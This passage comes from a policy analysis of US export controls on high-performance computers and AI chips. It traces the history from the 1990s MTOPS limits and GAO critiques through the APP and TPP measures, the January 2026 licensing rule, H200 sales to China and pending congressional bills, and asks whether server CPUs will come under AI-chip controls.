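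This puts a lower bound on any workable limit, and military needs put an upper bound on it, because a limit is pointless if the computers below it can do all the work that worries the government. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) lists three conditions for effective controls. There must be important national security problems that need high-performance computers, countries of concern must be able to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible.

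In 1995, there seemed to be some room between the bounds. The Stanford study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Many of the US government's national security programs used computers of around 7,000 MTOPS, or of 10,000 and above. The limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers in Tier 3 fits this reasoning.

By 2002, computers of 190,000 MTOPS or less could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs, according to GAO. If the administration was right about what it could enforce, a limit high enough to be enforceable therefore protected very little.

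The study used six factors to judge whether a computer's export could be controlled: its power, size, price, number sold, sales channels and how easily an owner could upgrade it. The 1998 follow-up added foreign supply. The evidence was stronger for some factors than for others.

Goodman and his colleagues thought a computer model became difficult to track once somewhere between 200 and several thousand units had been sold. They also expected any model to become uncontrollable after two years on the open market, as its first owners began replacing their machines and the manufacturer lost track of the old ones. The Defense Department later told GAO that four- and eight-processor computers would sell in the millions. An industry forecast for 2000 was much lower, at about 550,000 four-processor computers and fewer than 200,000 with eight, but both figures were still far above several thousand.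 GAO replied that most of these computers would go to buyers in the United States and Tier 1 countries, whose governments had export controls of their own.

Someone could carry a laptop that exceeded the limit across a border in a briefcase, and a small server was not much harder to move. Sales through distributors made these computers even harder to track. GAO examined manufacturers' records and found that one company had reported the end use of several computers sold overseas as "resale", so the government did not know who had them.

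The weakest argument for higher limits was that buyers could get comparable computers from foreign suppliers. GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market. Their only global competitors were three Japanese companies, and Japan had similar export controls. US officials believed that India's Param computers ran at about 2,000 MTOPS and China's at about 2,500, although China had announced one rated at 13,000. An Energy Department official said that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

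The Commerce Department dismissed foreign availability as an outdated Cold War concept. In its view, the test was whether a buyer could get the machine anywhere, including from an American company's distributor. That is a reasonable view of enforcement, but it makes the argument partly circular, since the computers were available mainly because of American exports. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO something similar.

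Many servers had empty processor slots, so a company could export a four-slot server with one processor and the buyer could add three more later without telling anyone. In 1999, a company could ship single processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence, under a separate processor rule that BIS changed in 2003. But three of the largest sellers of eight-processor Pentium servers told GAO that customers had to come back to them to have new chips modified. As of 1998, the agencies had given GAO no evidence that a country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer.

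The most serious problem was that buyers could connect ordinary computers into a cluster and divide a large calculation among them. By May 1999, people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, while the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 was still 7,000. Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, estimated in February 2000 that clustering added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers. It also found that clusters achieved up to about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines.

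Clusters could not replace every supercomputer. Some calculations cannot be split into parts that run at the same time, and officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. The government never settled how much these drawbacks mattered. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that clusters did not match purpose-built machines, while the State Department considered them equivalent for the vast majority of uses.

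Together, the tests support the claim that a limit of 2,000 MTOPS had become unenforceable by 1999, when it covered single-processor desktops. They give much less support to the later limits, which the government based on servers with eight or 32 processors.

### How the defence act for fiscal 1998 slowed the rises

Congress was unhappy with the 1996 reform. Since then, 17 American computers had illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to export violations and received a fine of $8.5 million. In November 1997, Congress added new conditions in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998:

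- Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any reviewing agency objected within 10 days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.
- The Commerce Department had to check on each of these computers after delivery.
- Before changing the limits for Tier 3, the president had to report to Congress on foreign availability, the military uses of the newly released computers and the effect of those uses on national security.
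- A new notice level could take effect only 180 days after this report.

The president could immediately raise the performance level above which sales to civilian buyers needed a license, but raising the level above which exporters had to give notice took longer. In July 1999, the White House said computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were uncontrollable, yet exporters had to keep giving notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000. The G4 and the Athlon reached the market during those months.

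| New notice level (MTOPS) | Report to Congress | In force | Next rise announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | July 1999 | January 2000 | February 2000 |
| 12,500 | February 2000 | August 2000 | August 2000 |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | February 2001 | January 2001 |

The August 2000 date for the 12,500 level is 180 days after the president's report. Each new level was out of date almost as soon as it took effect, and the last was out of date even before it took effect. In August 2000, the White House described 28,000 as a realistic level "for the next six months", but the law made exporters wait about that long before they could use it. Exporters stopped having to file these notices in March 2001, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

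The notices stopped some sales. GAO examined about 940 of them and found that agencies had objected to 101, mostly because they suspected a link to military or weapons work. Of the resulting licence applications, the Commerce Department approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked those sales.

The checks after delivery worked less well. The Commerce Department completed 104 of the 390 it was required to make for fiscal year 1998, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. China decided when American officials could visit, and by 2002 more than 700 checks there were outstanding. Even when officials completed a check, they could usually confirm only that the computer was still in the right place.

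### GAO's criticism and the administration's reply

GAO agreed that computers were getting faster, but objected mainly that the government kept raising the limits without finding out what China, Russia and others would do with the extra speed.

In 1998, GAO found that the Stanford study gave no empirical evidence that computers below its chosen speeds were uncontrollable. The study also had not assessed how countries of concern could use the computers, although the government had asked for this. Goodman explained that the government did not collect the information this required. The Defense Department had not assessed the threat either, because nobody had asked it to.

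The Energy Department completed such an assessment, for nuclear weapons programs, in June 1998, two and a half years after the limits rose. It concluded that faster computers would help China most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could also make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS than before, because they had gained data from their tests that May. A country with no nuclear experience would need only personal computers for the simple weapons it could build. The danger therefore depended on the buyer's knowledge as well as the computer's speed, but a single limit for about 50 countries could not account for differences in knowledge.

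The president's later reports to Congress did not satisfy GAO. The 1999 report did not define "widely available" or "uncontrollable", so GAO could not judge whether the new limits were justified. The August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 military applications that the Defense Department's source listed at speeds up to 28,000 MTOPS.

GAO made its strongest case against the rise to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration had told Congress that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. GAO found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making one, and some of the others had no plans to. The forecast came from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had done no formal study to check it. There was also little sign that the old limit was hurting sales. In 2001, companies applied for only 16 licences to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and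 the department approved 15.

The Commerce Department defended the decisions in 1998 by arguing that computing power was not a "choke point" for weapons production, because a country also needed expertise and data. In 1999, the Commerce and Defense departments said that the most serious security issue was the US military's reliance on a strong American computer industry, which needed foreign sales to stay ahead. GAO answered that only 6 per cent of exported high-performance computers had gone to Tier 3 countries between January 1996 and September 1997, so requiring licences for those countries was unlikely to threaten the industry.

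In its 2002 reply, the State Department accepted that the president's report had gaps but maintained that the government could no longer control high-performance computers effectively. If so, a better study of military uses would have described the danger without giving officials any way to prevent it. The Commerce Department quoted GAO's own December 2000 finding that clustering made controls on individual machines "ineffective."

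GAO responded that clusters were slower and harder to run, and that the new limit let buyers avoid these problems by importing a finished machine. This is a fair objection to the rise to 190,000, since few companies would have lost sales if the government had waited. It is a weaker objection to the 1999 rises, because the alternative then was to keep reviewing exports of desktop computers.

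## What replaced those limits, and does the precedent carry over to AI chips?

In 2003, BIS stopped limiting most ordinary microprocessors by speed but kept a control on military buyers. In 2006, it replaced CTP with a measure that counts only 64-bit arithmetic. This history is a fairly good guide to what may happen with server CPUs, which are again widely sold products whose performance is outgrowing fixed limits. It is a weaker guide to AI accelerators, because they are pulling away from CPUs, whereas in the 1990s ordinary processors were catching up with specialised ones.

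### The 2003 rule on microprocessors

Besides its limits on whole computers, the US government had a separate limit for single microprocessors, which it also had to keep raising. The limit rose from 3,500 to 4,500 MTOPS in June 2000 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revised Microprocessor Export Rules Announced by Commerce Department*, 2000). In March 2002, the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised it from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS.

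Ten months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the licence requirement for exporting most general-purpose microprocessors to most countries. Its *Revision of Export Controls for General Purpose Microprocessors* (2003) explains that manufacturers made these chips in very large volumes and sold them through many channels, and that BIS had to adjust the limits often to avoid spending "limited export control resources on mass market items". The change followed an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinates export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses.

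BIS moved the chips to 3A991, the weaker entry that also lists CPUs today. Chips of 6,500 MTOPS or more still needed a licence for a few countries, such as North Korea and Syria. A Pentium 4 would reach that level at about 2.4 GHz, based on Intel's 1999 estimate of the chip's work per cycle, so the remaining control covered processors in good desktop PCs. BIS kept some microprocessors under the stricter entry, including those with several fast ports for linking directly to other processors.

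The same rule added section 744.17 to the export regulations. It requires a company to get a licence to export a microprocessor if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the chip is for a military use or a military buyer in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS presumes that it will deny applications, and almost no licence exceptions apply. Military uses include building the chip into a cruise missile or a radar. Military buyers include armed forces, national police, intelligence agencies and anyone whose work is meant to support military uses.

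Section 744.17 is still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of the Microprocessor Military End-Use and End-User Control* (2014) extended it to chips with encryption functions, to transfers within a country, and to software and technology for making the chips. The speed limit in the current text, eCFR's *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors*, is 5 billion floating-point operations per second. One Intel core with two 512-bit vector units performs 32 operations per cycle on 64-bit numbers, or 96 billion per second at 3 GHz. Almost every server CPU is far over the limit, so whether a sale needs a licence under this section depends only on the buyer and the use. Even if the bureau exempted CPUs from 3A090, a sale to the Chinese military would still need a licence.

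A control on buyers doesn't go out of date as chips get faster, but buyers can hide who they are. In 2015, the US government blocked Intel from selling its best Xeons to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the military. According to Gregory Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published in October 2022 by the Washington think tank CSIS, direct sales ended, but shell companies kept buying the chips and the university built new supercomputers with them. BIS had given up its speed limit because there were too many chips to track, but it returned to speed limits for AI chips because it couldn't reliably track the buyers either.

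### How APP works

The 2003 rule freed single chips, but whole computers still had a limit. A Federal Register (2003) notice raised the one in the control list from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS that December. In April 2006, BIS replaced it with a limit on Adjusted Peak Performance (APP):

**APP = weight × peak 64-bit floating-point operations per second, in trillions, summed over all processors**

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, and BIS gives the result in weighted teraflops (WT). "Vector processor" here means a specialised supercomputer processor whose vector registers each hold at least 64 numbers. The vector units in a modern server CPU hold only eight 64-bit numbers at a time, so the CPU gets the lower weight.

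BIS wanted to replace CTP because it rated cheap processors too highly. By 2006, ordinary PC processors had instructions for arithmetic on short numbers, intended for sound and video. In the Federal Register notice that introduced APP, BIS estimated that counting this arithmetic overstated the processors' ability in scientific computing by as much as a factor of two. APP leaves out short-number arithmetic, and its weights favour vector supercomputers, which reached more of their theoretical speed in practice.

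APP is simpler than CTP, but an advisory committee still wrote 32 pages of instructions for it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006).

The limit still had to rise under the new measure, where it started at 0.75 WT. Wassenaar members agreed to increases in December 2009, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and in December 2015, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). In March 2023, the limit went from 29 to 70 WT, which made it 93 times the original after 17 years. It had doubled about every 2.6 years on average.

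The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised the limit in 2023 because servers with 32 processors were close to the old limit of 29 WT and would probably exceed it with the latest chips, according to its *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). BIS expected the new limit to leave room for "a few years' growth". The Bush administration had also pointed to servers with 32 processors when it chose a limit of 190,000 MTOPS in 2002.

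### Why matrix engines hardly affect APP

AMX in today's Xeons multiplies numbers of at most 16 bits, so it adds nothing to APP. The 64-bit speed of the Xeon 6980P comes from its vector units:

128 cores × 32 operations × 3.2 GHz = 13.1 trillion operations per second

APP = 0.3 × 13.1 = 3.9 WT

It would take 18 of these CPUs in one computer to exceed 70 WT.

SME can add a little to a CPU's APP, because Arm offers 64-bit multiplication as an optional part of it. A 512-bit unit with this option performs 64 MACs per cycle on 64-bit numbers, compared with 1,024 on 8-bit numbers. If a 64-core CPU had one such unit in every core and ran at 2.0 GHz, the units would add 4.9 WT to its APP and have a TPP of 2,097.

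The table compares the two measures for the 6980P and two Nvidia GPUs, using Nvidia's peak 64-bit speeds and assuming the GPUs get the lower weight. The TPP of the H100, the A100's successor, comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which gives a total of 253,184 for 16 H100s.

| Chip | APP | Share of the 70 WT limit | TPP | Share of the 4,800 limit |
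|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P, 3.2 GHz | 3.9 | 6% | 6,711 | 140% |
| A100 | 5.9 | 8% | 4,992 | 104% |
| H100 | 20.1 | 29% | 15,824 | 330% |

AI accelerators score very low on APP too, so BIS could not use it in place of TPP. APP, which measures 64-bit speed, is also becoming less relevant to these chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while 64-bit speed took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double.

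BIS can't simply repeat its 2006 solution. It could ignore short-number arithmetic then because the scientific work it worried about needed 64-bit numbers. But AI models run on short numbers, and AMX does the same kind of arithmetic as an accelerator. Any measure that excluded short-number arithmetic would miss most of what BIS wants to control.

### How far the resemblance goes

In both periods, BIS set a fixed limit and ordinary processors exceeded it. In 1999, the 2,000 MTOPS limit was 81 per cent of the Apple G4's score. The TPP limit of 4,800 is 72 per cent of the 6980P's score at its ordinary all-core turbo.

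But the G4 was in a desktop computer, while the 6980P is at the top of Intel's server range. Laptop CPUs still reach only about one-eighteenth of the limit. In this respect, the present looks more like 1996 or 1997, when the limits had started to look low but PCs had not yet reached them.

Ordinary processors also improved faster in the 1990s than they do now. CTP rose by about 65 per cent a year from the Pentium Pro of late 1995 to the 733 MHz Pentium III of October 1999. The TPP of Intel's top Xeon has risen by 24 per cent a year since 2023. A fixed limit should last longer now, except when a manufacturer adds a matrix engine and multiplies a processor's TPP in one generation.

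The measures have been ambiguous in both periods, and manufacturers have had reasons to exploit this. Under the interconnect criterion that BIS dropped in 2023, for example, a maker could understate the speed of a chip's connections or sell a chip whose speed the buyer could change later, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* points out. Exporters have a similar choice with CPUs, because it is unsettled which clock speed to use.

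The administrative argument from 2003 also fits server CPUs well. They too are sold through distributors to many civilian buyers, and every licence application or NAC notice for a web server takes up time that officials could spend on accelerators.

### The gap between specialised and ordinary processors

The main argument against the analogy is that AI accelerators are far faster than CPUs, so regulators could set a limit between the two. In the 1990s there was often no such gap, because many of the fastest supercomputers were built from ordinary processors. ASCI Red, at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was the world's fastest computer in 1999 and had more than 9,000 Intel processors from the Pentium family.

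A few companies still made specialised vector processors, which are a fairer comparison with today's accelerators. The table uses processors from the Japanese company NEC, which were among the fastest and were subject to Japan's similar export controls. The first three rows give peak speeds in billions of 64-bit operations per second, the precision that mattered for scientific computing. The other rows give TPP.

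| Year | Specialised processor | Ordinary processor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | NEC SX-4: 2 | Pentium Pro, 200 MHz: 0.2 | 10 |
| 1999 | NEC SX-5: 8 | AMD Athlon, 700 MHz: 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 2006 | NEC SX-8R: 35 | Intel Core 2 Extreme, 2.93 GHz: 23 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | A100: 4,992 | 40-core CPU without AMX, 2.5 GHz: 205 | 24 |
| 2023 | H100: 15,824 | Xeon 8490H: 2,851 | 5.6 |
| 2025 | B300: about 56,000 | Xeon 6980P: 6,711 | 8.3 |

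The figure for Nvidia's B300 is an estimate. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a change in US policy would reduce the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. If the slower chip in the second comparison is Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, the faster chip has a TPP of about 56,000.

The gap today is similar in size to that of the late 1990s, but it is now widening. Vector processors lost nearly all their lead in ten years. Accelerators lost much of theirs when Intel added AMX, but have since pulled ahead again. Accelerator performance doubles every 1.43 years, which is growth of 62 per cent a year, compared with 24 per cent for the top Xeons. If both rates continued, the gap would double about every two and a half years.

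New matrix engines could interrupt this. Intel's 256-core Diamond Rapids would have a TPP of 13,422 at 3.2 GHz, which would cut the B300's lead to 4.2 times, although Nvidia will have faster GPUs by then. The B300 has about 42 times the TPP of AMD's largest Venice CPU running at its base clock.

So a limit could fit between the best CPUs and the best accelerators. But BIS set the limits low enough to cover the A100, which has a lower TPP than the 6980P. No limit based on TPP alone could exempt every current Xeon and still cover the A100.

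Buyers could also try to make up for slower processors by using more of them, as they did with clusters in the 1990s. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that a B300 costs almost five times as much as a top Intel or AMD CPU and uses 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power. Replacing one B300 with 8.3 Xeons would therefore cost about 1.7 times as much and use roughly three to four times the power. Lawrence Livermore's estimate for clusters in 2000 was an extra 10 to 30 per cent. The real penalty for using CPUs is probably much larger than these figures suggest, since TPP exaggerates how well they run AI models.

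### Control over the supply chain

Allen's argument for the current controls depends on their breadth as well as the speed of the chips. In October 2022, the government restricted AI chips, the software for designing them, the equipment for manufacturing them and the components of that equipment, all at once. Allen concedes that limits on chips alone would have given Chinese chip designers a protected home market. The other restrictions were meant to stop those designers from getting competitive chips made.

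The 1990s limits on finished computers had no comparable support, but the difference is smaller than it appears. American companies dominated the computer market then too, and buyers still got around the limits by connecting ordinary machines. China has also made progress despite the newer restrictions. Allen noted that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, reached mass production of 14-nanometre chips eight years after Intel. Within a year of his article, Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), an article critical of the controls, reports that Chinese suppliers' share of their domestic market for chip-making equipment rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

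Remote access was another weakness. The same article describes a plan by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. Even if each chip had only the TPP of an H100, their combined TPP would be 570 million, or 47 times the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule. BIS can now use that rule to control such projects, as long as the computing power is concentrated in large data centres.

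These measures make it harder to manufacture or rent large numbers of accelerators, but they do little about the difficulty of tracking common products, which Goodman and his colleagues described. A great many distributors can resell an advanced server CPU, even though only a few foundries can make one.

### What writers have made of the precedent

James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, thinks limits on AI chips will fail for the same reasons as those on supercomputers. In CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, he says buyers could get around the MTOPS limits by combining slower chips, and the government had to keep updating the limits as chips improved. He adds that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. But in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, he says restrictions on manufacturing equipment have set China back by years, and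 he recommends selling China chips but not the means to make them.

The history of APP supports Lewis's view that the limits need constant updating. His point about combining chips is weaker for AI, because using slower processors now costs more than it did in 2000. It's also hard to know how much of China's investment in chips was a response to American controls, since its government had other reasons to want a domestic industry.

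William Reinsch ran the Commerce Department's export controls under President Clinton, when the limits were rising fastest. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that strict American controls on products including high-performance computers encouraged buyers and other countries to find alternatives. But he doesn't conclude that the government should give up on controls. He writes that some technology always leaked, which mattered less when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it but could matter a great deal now.

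Lind and Mastanduno are more pessimistic in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws on the whole history of CoCom, the Cold War export control committee. They argue that control lists grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages allies to defect. If CPUs came under 3A090 simply because their scores rose, the controls would grow without anyone deciding that they should.

Defenders of the controls set a lower standard for success. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that restricting chips raises China's costs and delays its progress, which the controls could do even if many chips got through. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) defends performance-based limits on the grounds that buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling after BIS rewrote 3A090 in October 2023, which suggests that the new definition covered the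 right chips. It also argues that governments can concentrate on data centres, because it is unlikely that anyone could ever train the most powerful models on large numbers of home computers.

The smuggling is good evidence that the limits affect accelerators, but not that they affect CPUs. Intel classifies even its 128-core Xeon as a mass-market encryption product, so a civilian buyer in China can order one openly and has no reason to smuggle it.

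## Will regulators raise the limits?

BIS set the TPP limit of 4,800 in October 2022 and has never raised it, although the fastest AI accelerators now score more than ten times as much. When the government decided in January 2026 to let China buy faster chips, BIS changed how it reviews licence applications but kept the limits the same. Congress is now close to writing the same numbers into law. BIS is therefore unlikely to raise the limits for the sake of CPUs in the next few years.

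### The 4,800 limit since 2022

The limit was originally based on one product, Nvidia's A100. In August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the A100, the H100, or any later chip that roughly matched the A100 in both speed and links to other chips. BIS set numerical thresholds for both in October. The A100's TPP of 4,992 is just above the speed threshold.

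BIS dropped the interconnect bandwidth test a year later but kept the TPP limit of 4,800. It has revised its chip rules several times since then without changing any TPP or performance density limit.

| Nvidia GPU | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3.3 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 12 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | 29 |

The figure for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, is based on the 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second that Nvidia advertises for training. For running trained models, Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion, which would raise the TPP to 200,000 if BIS accepted it.

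The widening gap seems deliberate. In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now needed as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit suits that aim because it holds Chinese buyers near the level of a 2020 chip while the best chips improve. Faster accelerators therefore give BIS no reason to raise the limit.

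### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Until then, the Bureau (BIS) had presumed it would deny applications to export paragraph a data-centre chips to China. It now reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

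BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is closer to both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set them just above an existing product's specifications.

Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which data can move between a chip and all its DRAM, the usual type of main memory. It includes memory inside the chip's package, such as HBM, and memory outside it. A chip with six memory stacks that each transfer 800 GB/s has a total of 4,800 GB/s. The exporter can leave out bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches through its links to other chips only if the figure for interconnect bandwidth already includes it, so a manufacturer can't hide memory bandwidth by moving the memory elsewhere in the system.

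To get case-by-case review, an exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- It must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or use foundry capacity needed for them.
- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau can be no more than half the total shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer cannot be a military or intelligence user, and must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers.
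- The exporter must list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications of every shipment, though it can test a sample.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre abroad.

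If ECCN 3A090 covers CPUs, the Xeon 6980P would qualify for case-by-case review, since its TPP is 6,711 at the ordinary all-core turbo and its memory bandwidth is far below 6,500 GB/s. But the conditions are poorly suited to CPUs. Intel's revenue from customers in China has been about as large as its revenue from American customers, so capping shipments to China at half the US total could constrain its sales there. The laboratory would also have to confirm the chip's TPP, although BIS has never said which clock speed to use for a CPU.

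In its summary of the rule, BIS limits the easier review to chips that were on sale in the United States when it published the rule, but the amended regulations do not include this condition. If BIS enforces it, Intel's Diamond Rapids, due in 2027, will not qualify.

### H200 sales under the new policy

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In July 2026, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler also pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia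 H200 Exports to China*.

The Chinese government was also holding up sales. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the government had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

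Political decisions in both countries seem to have affected these sales more than any technical limit did, since the H200's specifications never changed. The episode also makes a higher limit less likely, because the US government allowed sales of a chip with more than three times the permitted TPP without rewriting 3A090, on terms it could tighten again.

### Chip limits in Congress

Several bills would put definitions of controlled chips into law. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chipmakers to certify, before exporting advanced chips to China, that American customers had priority, according to Mondaq. Its definition used either the existing control-list entries or numerical limits, for chips designed or marketed for data centres, according to congress.wiki's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*. The largest Xeons would probably have met that definition.

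The Senate included the act in its defence bill in October 2025, but Congress removed it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, regards the January 2026 rule as a partial victory because BIS adopted the principle of serving American customers first, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

Banks also sponsors the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which contains the most detailed definition. The House's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) covers any chip that BIS classifies under 3A090 and any chip that reaches the TPP and density limits of paragraph a or b. It also covers any chip with at least 1,400 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, or a combined total of 1,700 GB/s.

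The House bill exempted only products not designed or marketed for data centres, so a server CPU over the limits would have needed a licence for export to China.

Four months later, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) added an exclusion for "microprocessor microcircuits, such as central processing units", as long as they are not GPUs or similar products. In June, the House sponsor, Brian Mast, used the same wording in an amendment offered to the House defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

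The exclusion matters because the Senate bill also created a stricter category of "restricted" chips, which BIS could never license for China. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if it has a density of at least 21 and a TPP of at least 1,600. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is also restricted if it reaches the TPP and density limits of paragraph a or b. Without the exclusion, Intel could not have sold Diamond Rapids to Chinese data centres, while Nvidia could still have applied to sell the faster but older H200. The drafters evidently realised that CPUs could reach these limits.

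The exclusion would exempt CPUs from the new law but leave 3A090 unchanged, so BIS could still require a licence for them under its own rules.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. As introduced in 2025, it set no performance limits of its own and relied on BIS's control-list entries, so it would cover any CPU that BIS considered controlled. A third bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

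All three bills are now close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. In July, Senate leaders put them in a package of amendments that shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include them in the final bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that negotiators might release the text within days. Until they do, it will be unclear whether the CPU exclusion has survived. Congress could still remove the measures, as it did with the GAIN AI Act.

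### Why a limit in law is harder to change

BIS can change its own limits quickly. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day BIS published it, and BIS did not have to ask for public comment first. Under the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced, changing a number would take much longer:

1. The Commerce Department sends Congress a national strategy on AI.
2. BIS waits 24 months.
3. At least 30 days before the change, the department consults two congressional committees and sends them an updated strategy.
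4. A committee of the agencies that review export licences approves the change by majority vote.

The change must also not harm national security. If the department submitted its strategy in June 2027, BIS could not change a limit before June 2029. This two-year wait is about four times the 180 days in the defence act for fiscal 1998.

The bill also freezes the definition of TPP as of 1 January 2026. If BIS later adopted a standard clock speed for CPUs, the new method would apply to 3A090 but not automatically to the law.

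But the bill, if passed, could make it easier to raise the limits in 3A090. Accelerators would still need a licence for China under Congress's own limits, so BIS could raise the 3A090 limits to help CPUs without releasing A100s to Chinese buyers. However, the higher limits would also apply to countries the bill doesn't cover, including some where BIS fears that buyers will pass chips on to China.

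### What a higher limit would release

The best argument for higher limits is the paperwork that CPUs could create. BIS expected the January 2026 rule to add only about 100 licence applications a year. If 2,000 Chinese companies each bought controlled Xeons once a year under License Exception NAC, BIS would receive 2,000 notices, mostly for ordinary business servers.

Lost sales are a weaker argument for raising the limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market in China, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Intel could make the same argument, because Huawei also makes server CPUs. But a Chinese company that couldn't buy a large Xeon could still buy an AMD CPU with no matrix engine, so some of Intel's lost revenue would go to another American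 company. It is also too early to argue that the limits cover mass-market products, because only the largest Xeons exceed 4,800.

The main argument against higher limits is that buyers can combine many slower chips. About 11 A100s have the same total TPP as one B300. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tight controls, quotes an AI lead at the Chinese company Alibaba as saying that America's advantage in computing power may be "one to two orders of magnitude". If Chinese developers are that short of computing power, even old accelerators would help them.

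Whether a rise would release old accelerators depends on which numbers BIS changed. If it raised the TPP limit from 4,800 to 7,000 and extended paragraph b to match, the Xeon 6980P would move from paragraph a to paragraph b, because its density is probably about 3. The A100 would stay in paragraph a because its density of 6.04 exceeds the separate density limit of 5.92, and so would the much denser H100. Some less dense accelerators would also move to paragraph b, such as AMD's MI250, a 2021 chip with a TPP of about 5,800 and a density of about 4.

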